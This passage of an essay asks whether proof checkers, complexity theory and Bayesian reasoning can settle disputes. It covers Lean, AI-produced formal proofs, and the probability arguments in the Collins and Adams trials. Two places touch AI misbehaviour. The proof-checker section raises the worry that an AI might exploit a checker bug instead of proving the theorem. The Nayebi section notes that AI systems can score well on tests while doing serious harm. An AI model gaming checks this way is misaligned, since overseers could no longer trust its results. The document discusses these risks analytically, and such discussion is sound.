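Presburger arithmetic is much harder to decide. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that for some constant c greater than zero, every decision procedure for it needs more than 2<sup>2<sup>cn</sup></sup> steps on some statements of length n, once n is large enough. If c were 1/10 and the bound already applied at 100 symbols, some statement of that length would need more than 2<sup>1024</sup> steps, a number with 309 digits. A faster computer or a better program cannot get around this, because the bound applies to every possible method. Fischer and Rabin proved a similar bound on the length of proofs, so for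 the worst statements, even a proof supplied by someone else would be too long for the parties to read. Most short Presburger statements that arise in practice are not this hard, and software that checks other programs for errors routinely settles them.

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input, n. Three of these classes are especially relevant to disputes.

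**P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in at most about n<sup>k</sup> steps, for some fixed k, which theorists call polynomial time. One is finding the largest number that divides two others. Leibniz's method with the two rods does this, and it takes at most five divisions per digit of the smaller number if each step uses division instead of repeated subtraction.

**NP** contains the problems where someone with a solution can prove it to others in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the American computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying all the groups.

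**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. A computer can explore one line of play at a time, reusing the same memory, to find out whether the player to move can force a win. It is harder to give someone a proof that she can, because the proof needs a reply to every move her opponent might make. Theorists compare AI debate to games like this because a debater's claim stands only if the debater can answer every objection.

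Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly find any solution that it can quickly check. Gödel raised a version of it in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, asking how fast a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of a given length. If P equalled NP and the method for finding solutions were practical, people could find any reasonably short proof about as easily as they could check it. If P and NP differ, then for some questions a person who had the answer could convince everyone of it in minutes, but nobody could find it in a reasonable time.

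### P versus NP in December 2026

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 3 December 2026 that the problem was still open. By then, AI systems had settled two related questions.

The October result concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP problem. The input is a list of conditions, each requiring that at least one of three things hold, and the question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains how an algorithm found by OpenAI disproved this, though the algorithm is still far from polynomial time. It has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup>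 variables and clauses, so no computer could store an input large enough for the new idea to make a difference.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Their proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. No polynomial in the table's size bounds the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) warns that this does not settle P versus NP, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computers.

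Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be settled. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm and nobody has a good approach. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent, up from 95 before the VP result. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt a proof was "not far". By then OpenAI had also proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices, a problem he had never expected to be much easier than P versus NP. Fortnow may well be right that nobody has a good approach today, but after the results of autumn 2026, that seems a weak basis for a prediction about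 a whole lifetime.

### Did Turing and Gödel refute Leibniz?

People often read these theorems as the end of Leibniz's plan. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, presents Gödel's result as proof that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything". That is fair if a "theory of everything" means a single formal system that proves every mathematical truth, and it does count against Leibniz, who thought that the analysis of any truth of arithmetic must come to an end. Gödel showed that no consistent system whose axioms a machine can recognise gives a finite proof of every arithmetical truth. The halting theorem also rules out a universal calculator for arguments in first-order logic, so if a conclusion does not follow, two philosophers who try to settle the question by calculation might never find out.

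Undecidability is a property of infinite classes of questions, so the theorems do not show that any particular dispute is impossible to settle. For a single yes-or-no question, there is always a program that gives the right answer, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is correct. This does not help someone who does not know which program to trust. The halting theorem rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but programmers still prove every day that particular programs do.

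Many practical disputes also avoid the problem because they concern a known, finite number of things. Whether some councillor has the trust of all the others is a first-order question, but in a council of twelve a clerk can answer it by asking everyone. The arguments over the bridge got stuck on evidence, wording and values, and a decision procedure for all of logic would not have helped with any of these.

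A better objection to Leibniz's plan is that a procedure guaranteed to finish may still take too long, and the parties may not know beforehand whether their dispute is one of the hard cases.

### When the axioms leave a question open

Incompleteness does affect some individual questions, though only relative to a choice of axioms. The most famous is the continuum hypothesis. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. In the 1870s Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so infinite sets come in different sizes. He hypothesized that no set has a size between those two.

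Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either, provided the axioms are consistent. Gödel described a universe of sets where the axioms and the hypothesis are all true, and Cohen found a way to construct models where the axioms are true but the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis followed from the axioms, or contradicted them, one of these constructions would be impossible.

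Showing that a statement is independent of certain axioms can sometimes settle whether it is true. Suppose someone showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove that a certain program runs forever. Then the program does run forever, because if it stopped, a record of its steps would prove that it stopped. This argument does not work for the continuum hypothesis, because no finite record of steps could show that it is false.

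Mathematicians can therefore agree on every proof and still disagree about the continuum hypothesis. Gödel thought the hypothesis was either true or false and that people needed new axioms to find out which. Others hold that there are many legitimate universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. Mathematicians now argue about which axioms to accept and whether there is a single right choice.

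History may have influenced that choice. In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2026) imagines a different past for the calculus. Leibniz worked with infinitely small quantities, which later mathematicians replaced because nobody had made them precise. If his successors had given exact axioms for a number system containing these quantities, they would have wanted to know that only one such system existed. The continuum hypothesis guarantees this, so they might have come to see it as an obvious axiom.

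A proof can show that two mathematical principles are incompatible, but not which of them to keep. Frontier's *The ABCD hypothesis* (2026) describes a rival rule for comparing infinite sizes, which William Chan of TU Wien published in October. The rule contradicts the axiom of choice, one of the standard axioms, so a mathematician who wants the rule has to give up that axiom.

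## Which disputes have computers settled by checking proofs?

Mathematicians disagree more often about whether a particular proof is correct than about axioms, which they seldom dispute. Undecidability does not prevent a computer from checking a proof that is already written out in full. Mathematicians have traditionally relied on expert referees to check proofs for journals, but referees can miss errors and may be unable to verify a very long proof.

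### How a proof checker works

A proof checker takes a formal statement of a theorem and a proof object, which records the proof in steps small enough for the program to test. The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair consisting of a proof of p followed by a proof of q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a rule that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So one proof object for "if p and q, then q and p" is the rule "given the pair (x, y), return (y, x)". Lean determines that x proves p and y proves q, so (y, x) is a proof of q followed by a proof of p, as "q and p" requires. If the author had typed (x, y) by mistake, Lean would have found a proof of p where a proof of q belongs and rejected the proof. The proof objects of famous theorems are enormous, but their steps are about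 this simple.

Only a small part of Lean, the kernel, has to be correct. The rest helps people write proof objects, and mistakes there do no harm because the kernel checks every proof object. The kernel applies the same check whether the proof comes from a careful professor or from an AI system that often produces false statements.

The kernel is still a program and can have bugs. Lean's developers therefore recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that this worked well for years. He reports that AI models then became very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 they exposed a cluster of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. People also began to worry that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove, though Breitner has not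 seen one do so unprompted. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians have to take on trust.

### Kepler's oranges

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of space, about 74 per cent. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof he had finished with his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales followed a 1953 suggestion by the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth to reduce the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of local ones. Hales's list had about 5,000 entries, and a computer eliminated the rivals to Kepler's packing by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof consisted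 of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. In 2003, after about four years, he reported that the panel was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The referees had found no serious error but had run out of energy to keep checking. The journal published the text of the proof in 2005 anyway.

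So hardly anyone disputed that Kepler was right. But other people could not check Hales's proof, and appointing more referees would not have removed the last 1 per cent of doubt. In 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, using two older proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. The team finished in August 2014 and published its account in 2017 under 22 names. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and that the formal proof is about 500,000 lines long.

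The formal proof shows that Kepler was right, but it does not verify every line of the 1998 text, because it followed a reorganised version of the argument. Hales and his colleagues had meanwhile found errors in that text that needed repair. The main theorem, in HOL Light, states that Kepler's conjecture is true if certain inequalities hold and a list of arrangements is complete. Separate runs, which took about 5,000 processor-hours, checked the inequalities, and Isabelle checked the list. A person still had to confirm that these three results fitted together.

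Twenty work-years of translation was too much for any ordinary dispute, but in 2026 AI systems began translating proofs themselves. Hales reports that in September Anthropic's AI turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Authors can also cite earlier results from Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

### A proof that nobody had read

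The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The points where the function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

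On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), too many for even twelve referees to check.

It took the people who maintain Lean and its library a day to certify that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

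- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

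Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat this. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted instructions and the exported proof, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker, nanoda, checked it in 28 minutes, and con-leche took less than four. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks from Alpöge's original files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also covers a much shorter version, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted with Claude on 25 November. This version proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and all six checkers Rubinstein used accepted it.

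On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no formal version. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Somebody then has to work out whether each reported problem is real and whether the author can repair it, which Alpöge's readers did not have to do.

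They did have to accept some axioms, but Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. Two of these concern when Lean treats two things as equal, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. Someone who gave up choice for the sake of William Chan's rule could still accept the Riemann hypothesis, because it can be restated as a claim about whole numbers, and Gödel's work of 1938 implies that proofs of such claims never need choice. Lean's logic also assumes somewhat more than ordinary set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates proofs from set theory into a logic of Lean's type and back, but translating back into set theory requires extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Few number theorists are likely to reject the result over these extra assumptions.

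### Does the formal statement mean what people meant?

A checker confirms that a proof object proves a formal statement. People must judge whether that statement expresses the theorem they care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London who has done much to promote Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole-number solutions to a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right, but he uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false.

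A mistake in writing the formal statement would do little damage if it made the statement false, because no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse, because a proof may then pass while showing less than readers think.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement takes only two lines. In words, it is "for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2". (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an artificial one and the statement excludes it.) Mathematicians had also written the statement long before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described one 16 months earlier. In a still older mathlib change record,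 *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, the author wrote that they were adding a formal statement of the hypothesis "just for fun".

Other statements are far longer. Earlier in the autumn, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, because a typo in the definition of one group would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. But it doesn't rule out errors that make a theorem weaker.

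Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

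### A valid proof and a committee

Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the one that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used them for decades without a proof that the quantum versions are mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof for the pure theory, which contains the particles that carry the force but no matter. The written version ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI gave the material to a panel of five experts led by the physicist David Gross, which withheld it during the review. In early November, Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that mathematicians were pressing for its release.

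A computer had already checked that OpenAI's formal proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak. Such a theorem asserts that something with certain properties exists, and if the list of properties is too short, something other than Yang–Mills theory could satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

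They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. No kernel could have detected this, because a Lean file shows which library theorems a proof uses but need not record whose papers supplied the ideas, and missing credit does not make a proof invalid. Two physicists could agree that every line of the proof is correct and still disagree about how much of the achievement was OpenAI's.

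A checker also doesn't show which theorems matter. The kernel would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way it accepts a proof of "if p and q, then q and p", so somebody still has to decide which of OpenAI's 722 papers are worth reading.

Understanding the proof also takes longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof with the help of several AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions in the language of ordinary number theory. It proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for the rest. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most could not yet explain why.

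### The abc conjecture

The longest-running dispute over a proof in recent mathematics concerns the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers a and b with no common factor, their sum c, and the product d of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, which is much bigger than c. Occasionally c is bigger, as in 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. The conjecture is that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any number ε greater than zero, however small, c exceeds d<sup>1+ε</sup> in only finitely many cases.

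In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted what he described as a proof of the abc conjecture. It filled about 500 pages and used his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which hardly anyone else could follow. O'Neil (2012) objected in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

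In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki. They concluded that the proof fails at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The theory compares measurements made in several copies of the same mathematical structure. Scholze and Stix argued that once one spells out how the copies are related, the crucial inequality no longer gives any useful information. Mochizuki replied that they had wrongly treated copies as identical when the theory must keep them distinct, and so had discarded the theory. A journal based at his institute published the papers in 2021, but few people outside his circle changed their minds.

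A proof checker can't settle this dispute without a formal proof to check, and neither side has one. Writing one would require filling in Corollary 3.12 in complete detail, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone can do that. The dispute otherwise looks ideal for a proof checker, because the conjecture fits in a few lines of Lean and both sides work within standard mathematics.

Two efforts were under way in 2026. In one of them, *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) presents Lean as a means of communication as well as verification, and offers "skeletal" code for the passage leading to the disputed corollary. Lean lets an author type the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a skeleton can lay out an argument before every step has been proved. A skeleton cannot show that the missing step is true, but it could still be useful, because both sides would have to define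 the copies exactly and specify when two of them count as the same. That might narrow the dispute to a single line.

The other effort, Project LANA, launched on 31 March 2026 (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT*, 2026). Researchers from Japan, the Netherlands and Canada aim to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry, the field on which IUT draws, and then verify IUT. The ZEN Mathematics Center, which runs the project, acknowledges that mathematicians have reached no consensus on the theory. The project's interim report of 17 July covered remaining issues and the objections of Scholze and Stix (ZEN University, *“Project LANA” Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026). In early December there was still no sign of a finished formal proof.

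A finished proof in Lean would end the argument about whether the conjecture is true within days, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Lean cannot show that no better attempt exists, and Mochizuki could answer that the translators had misunderstood him. Now that AI can formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, the delay is evidence against him, but only weak evidence, because experts had agreed on the details of the proof of Fermat's theorem for decades and much of the groundwork for IUT is not yet in Lean. If someone proved the conjecture by another route, mathematicians would know it was true but could still argue about whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

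## Can probability calculations settle disputes about facts?

The two engineers who disagreed about hidden corrosion in the bridge had one bad scan and different prior beliefs about how likely corrosion was. A proof checker would not have helped them, because neither had a proof to check. Leibniz wanted people in this position to be able to demonstrate how probable each side's claim was. The closest method anyone has found is Bayes' rule, named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman.

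### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest when people express probabilities as odds. A probability of 1/4 is the same as odds of 1 to 3. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In *Trial by Mathematics*, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe (1971) gives the example of a juror who thinks a murder defendant is twice as likely to be guilty as innocent. She then learns that the defendant left town on the first available plane. If she thinks 20 per cent of guilty people would do this and 10 per cent of innocent people would, the ratio is 2. Multiplying her original odds of 2 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent probability of guilt.

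Even strong evidence can leave people with very different beliefs. Suppose a test result is a hundred times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who started with even odds ends at 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent. Someone who started at 1 to 1,000 ends at 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent. Although they agree about the strength of the evidence, the first is almost sure the claim is true and the second still thinks it is probably false.

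If more evidence of this kind keeps arriving, their probabilities will converge. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the sceptic's odds to 10 to 1, and a third raises them to 1,000 to 1, or 99.9 per cent. Her odds are always a thousand times lower than the other person's, but both probabilities approach 100 per cent. People who disagree about the likelihood ratios have no such guarantee. If one engineer thinks a certain reading is evidence of corrosion and the other thinks it is evidence against it, every further reading of that kind will move their estimates further apart.

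### Agreeing without showing the evidence

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that some people cannot "agree to disagree" at all. His theorem has three main assumptions:

- The two people have the same prior.
- Each of them revises it by Bayes' rule in the light of what she has learned, which may be quite different from what the other has learned.
- Their current probabilities for the claim are common knowledge, which means that both know the two numbers, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

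Under these conditions the two numbers must be equal. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) states that if people agreed in the past and their present views are common knowledge, those views must match. Neither person needs to know the other's evidence, because the other's number is itself evidence.

The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later described how two such people could reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn. For example, suppose exactly one of the bridge's nine joints, numbered 1 to 9, is cracked, and each is equally likely to be the cracked one. Joints 3 and 4 hang over a railway, so the engineers want to know the probability that the crack is in one of those two. Alice's instrument shows whether the crack is in joints 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's shows whether it is in joints 1–4, joints 5–8 or joint 9. Each knows how the other's instrument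 works but cannot see its reading. The crack is in fact in joint 1.

1. Alice's reading is 1–3, and one of those three joints is over the railway, so she announces 1/3. Had her reading been 7–9, she would have announced 0. Bob can therefore rule out joints 7–9, but he had already done so.
2. Bob's reading is 1–4, which includes both railway joints, so he announces 1/2. Alice can now rule out everything from 5 upwards, which she had also done already.
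3. Alice announces 1/3 again, and this time Bob learns something. If her reading had been 4–6, his last answer would have left her only joint 4, and she would have announced 1. So the crack is not in joint 4.
4. Bob is left with joints 1, 2 and 3, and he announces 1/3.

Alice changed Bob's mind by repeating herself, and neither of them mentioned a reading.

People can also agree in this way while missing an obvious truth. If Alice and Bob each see a different one of two fair coins and someone asks how likely the coins are to match, both will say 1/2. They agree at once and have nothing more to announce, though they would know the answer for certain if they told each other what they saw.

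*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that a conversation like this need not take absurdly long. Aaronson, who wrote the paper, had expected to prove that it could when people know a great deal. Two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, in about 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. For a 90 per cent chance of agreeing within ten percentage points, that is on the order of 1,000 messages. Each message can be as crude as "high", "medium" or "low".

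Disagreement can continue for only a limited number of announcements because the square of the announced estimate, averaged over everything the prior allows, can never exceed 1. As long as there is at least a δ chance that the next estimate will differ from the last by more than ε, each announcement raises this average by at least δε², so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

Real conversations are very different. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. If both were the kind of reasoners Aumann described, Alice should expect her answer to move Bob to 90 per cent on average, but few people go into an argument expecting that.

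The calculations can also be too large to carry out. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, a full prior has to cover 2<sup>10,000</sup> combinations. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out that Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power requires them to be able to work out correct probabilities from anything either of them might observe. The method uses random sampling to avoid going through all the combinations, but the amount of computation grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion for the ten-point agreement above. Aaronson concedes that the method is not practical.

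He still concluded that complexity was less of an obstacle than it had seemed, and that the real puzzle was why people's priors differ. Whatever caused the difference, perhaps a career or a kindergarten teacher, can be treated as evidence that arrived after an earlier time when the two people had the same prior. If we go back far enough, only their genes are left to explain the difference, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that she would have reversed with different genes. This is a good reason to hold one's priors loosely, but it doesn't help a town council much, because nobody can list everything that has happened to two engineers since birth and work out how much each event should count as evidence.

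### What it costs to start from different priors

In 2025 the computer scientist Aran Nayebi worked out how many messages are enough for parties with different priors to reach agreement. The parties may be people, AI systems or both. For two parties and one question, the number is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the world they have to consider.

The part with ε and δ resembles Aaronson's bound, and D accounts for the extra steps needed because the parties lack a common prior. Each message that surprises a party lets that party rule something out. After on the order of D such steps, the parties hold beliefs that people with a common prior could have held. They then adopt such a prior, though neither started with it, and continue as Aaronson described.

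D can be enormous. If each of nine joints might be sound or corroded, there are 512 possible states, which two patient engineers might work through. With 40 joints there are about a trillion. Nayebi's figure is an upper limit, so many conversations may finish much sooner. He also proved a lower limit that no method can beat in every case. It grows with the number of parties and the number of questions, but not with D.

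Nayebi concludes that people and AI systems cannot hope to agree on everything people care about, and should choose a short list of objectives instead. Any finite set of tests will also miss rare situations in which an AI system does serious harm while scoring well, so he recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous situations. His basic bound assumes that each party knows what the other might have observed. Alice knew how Bob's instrument divided up the joints, but a person supervising an AI system trained on billions of documents has no comparable knowledge of that system.

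### Twelve million to one

Courts have to decide questions of fact without any of these guarantees, and lawyers have sometimes tried to settle them by calculation. In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description. But Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbour had been unsure about Malcolm at a police line-up.

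The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who told the jury that one can multiply the probabilities of independent events. The prosecutor then suggested some probabilities himself:

| Characteristic | Suggested probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a mustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
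| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor invited the jury to treat this as the chance that the couple were innocent, and the jury convicted them.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned Malcolm's conviction. (Janet had not appealed.) The prosecution had no evidence for any of the six figures, and its own expert had said that he could not supply a figure for yellow cars. The characteristics were also not independent, since most men with beards also have mustaches. The witnesses might have been mistaken, or the driver might have worn a false beard.

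The judges' other objection would hold even if every figure had been right. The prosecutor had calculated the chance that a random couple would match the description, not the chance that a matching couple was innocent. If 12 million couples might have been in the area and each was equally suspect beforehand, the odds against any one of them being guilty were about 12 million to 1. By Bayes' rule, a match with a likelihood ratio of 12 million brings those odds to even. In an appendix, the judges calculated that with that many couples, and at least one known to fit the description, the chance that another couple also fitted it was more than 40 per cent.

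Lawyers now call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The arithmetic at the trial was correct, but the whole case depended on six invented inputs, an assumption of independence, and a prior that nobody had mentioned.

### Tribe against trial by mathematics

Tribe had been a clerk at the California court and had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion, which he disclosed only in 2004. His 1971 article argued against a more careful proposal by Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, to have an expert help jurors apply Bayes' rule. In their example, police find a woman's body and a knife with a palm print like her boyfriend's. Such prints occur in one case in a thousand. Each juror uses the other evidence to estimate the probability that the boyfriend is guilty, then looks up in a table how the print changes that estimate. A juror who starts at 25 per cent ends at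 99.7 per cent.

Tribe's most damaging objection was that this calculation leaves out whatever is hard to quantify. A guilty man might have worn gloves, and someone might have framed an innocent man by leaving his knife at the scene. If each of these has a probability of 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 9, and the juror who started at 25 per cent ends at only 75 per cent. Nobody at the trial could say whether 10 per cent was right. Tribe feared that jurors would neglect such possibilities because they had an impressive number, and that a calculation covering only some of the evidence could make verdicts less accurate than no calculation.

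He also doubted that jurors could turn a vague suspicion into a prior, since it might be pure chance whether someone wrote down 0.33 or 0.43. He worried too that they might multiply the probabilities of pieces of evidence that are not independent. Suppose a robbery took fifteen minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the accused in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes him more suspicious, because it puts him near the scene, but the two together clear him, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have committed the robbery.

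Finkelstein and Fairley had argued that jurors without the rule would often give too little weight to statistical evidence. In an informal survey, most people gave a lower probability of guilt than the rule would have given from their own starting estimates. Tribe worried that numbers distract jurors from what a defendant intended, but others have replied that defence lawyers can be trusted to raise the subject. LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) quotes a later book on mathematics in court, which says that "we neither can nor should throw math out of the courtroom" because so much forensic science now depends on it.

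Tribe's best argument itself uses Bayes' rule, to show how the risk of a frame-up affects the 99.7 per cent figure. He acknowledged this, and said that he objected to the formal use of such methods at trial, not to mathematical analysis as such. But one of his objections is about how a community ought to treat people, and it would apply even to a perfect calculation. A juror who has to write down a probability of guilt before the defence has spoken can no longer treat the accused as innocent until the end of the trial.

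### The numbers in R v Adams

In the 1990s, an English jury had to try something like Finkelstein and Fairley's method at the request of the defence. Denis Adams was on trial for rape. His DNA matched the attacker's, but he did not look like the man the victim had described, she had not picked him out at an identity parade, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi. His lawyers wanted the jury to see how much this evidence should count against the DNA match.

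Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, list the figures the jurors heard. The prior odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt. The victim's failure to identify Adams was nine times as likely if he was innocent, and the alibi was twice as likely. The prosecution said that the DNA of one unrelated man in 200 million would match, while the defence thought that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, might be more appropriate. Everything except the DNA makes the odds 3.6 million to 1 against guilt, so the result depends heavily on which match figure a juror accepts:

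| Chance that a random man's DNA would match | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | about 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | about 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | about 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

The other inputs were just as open to dispute. A juror who thought the failed identification was only three times as likely if the man was innocent as if he was guilty, rather than nine times, would triple all the odds of guilt.

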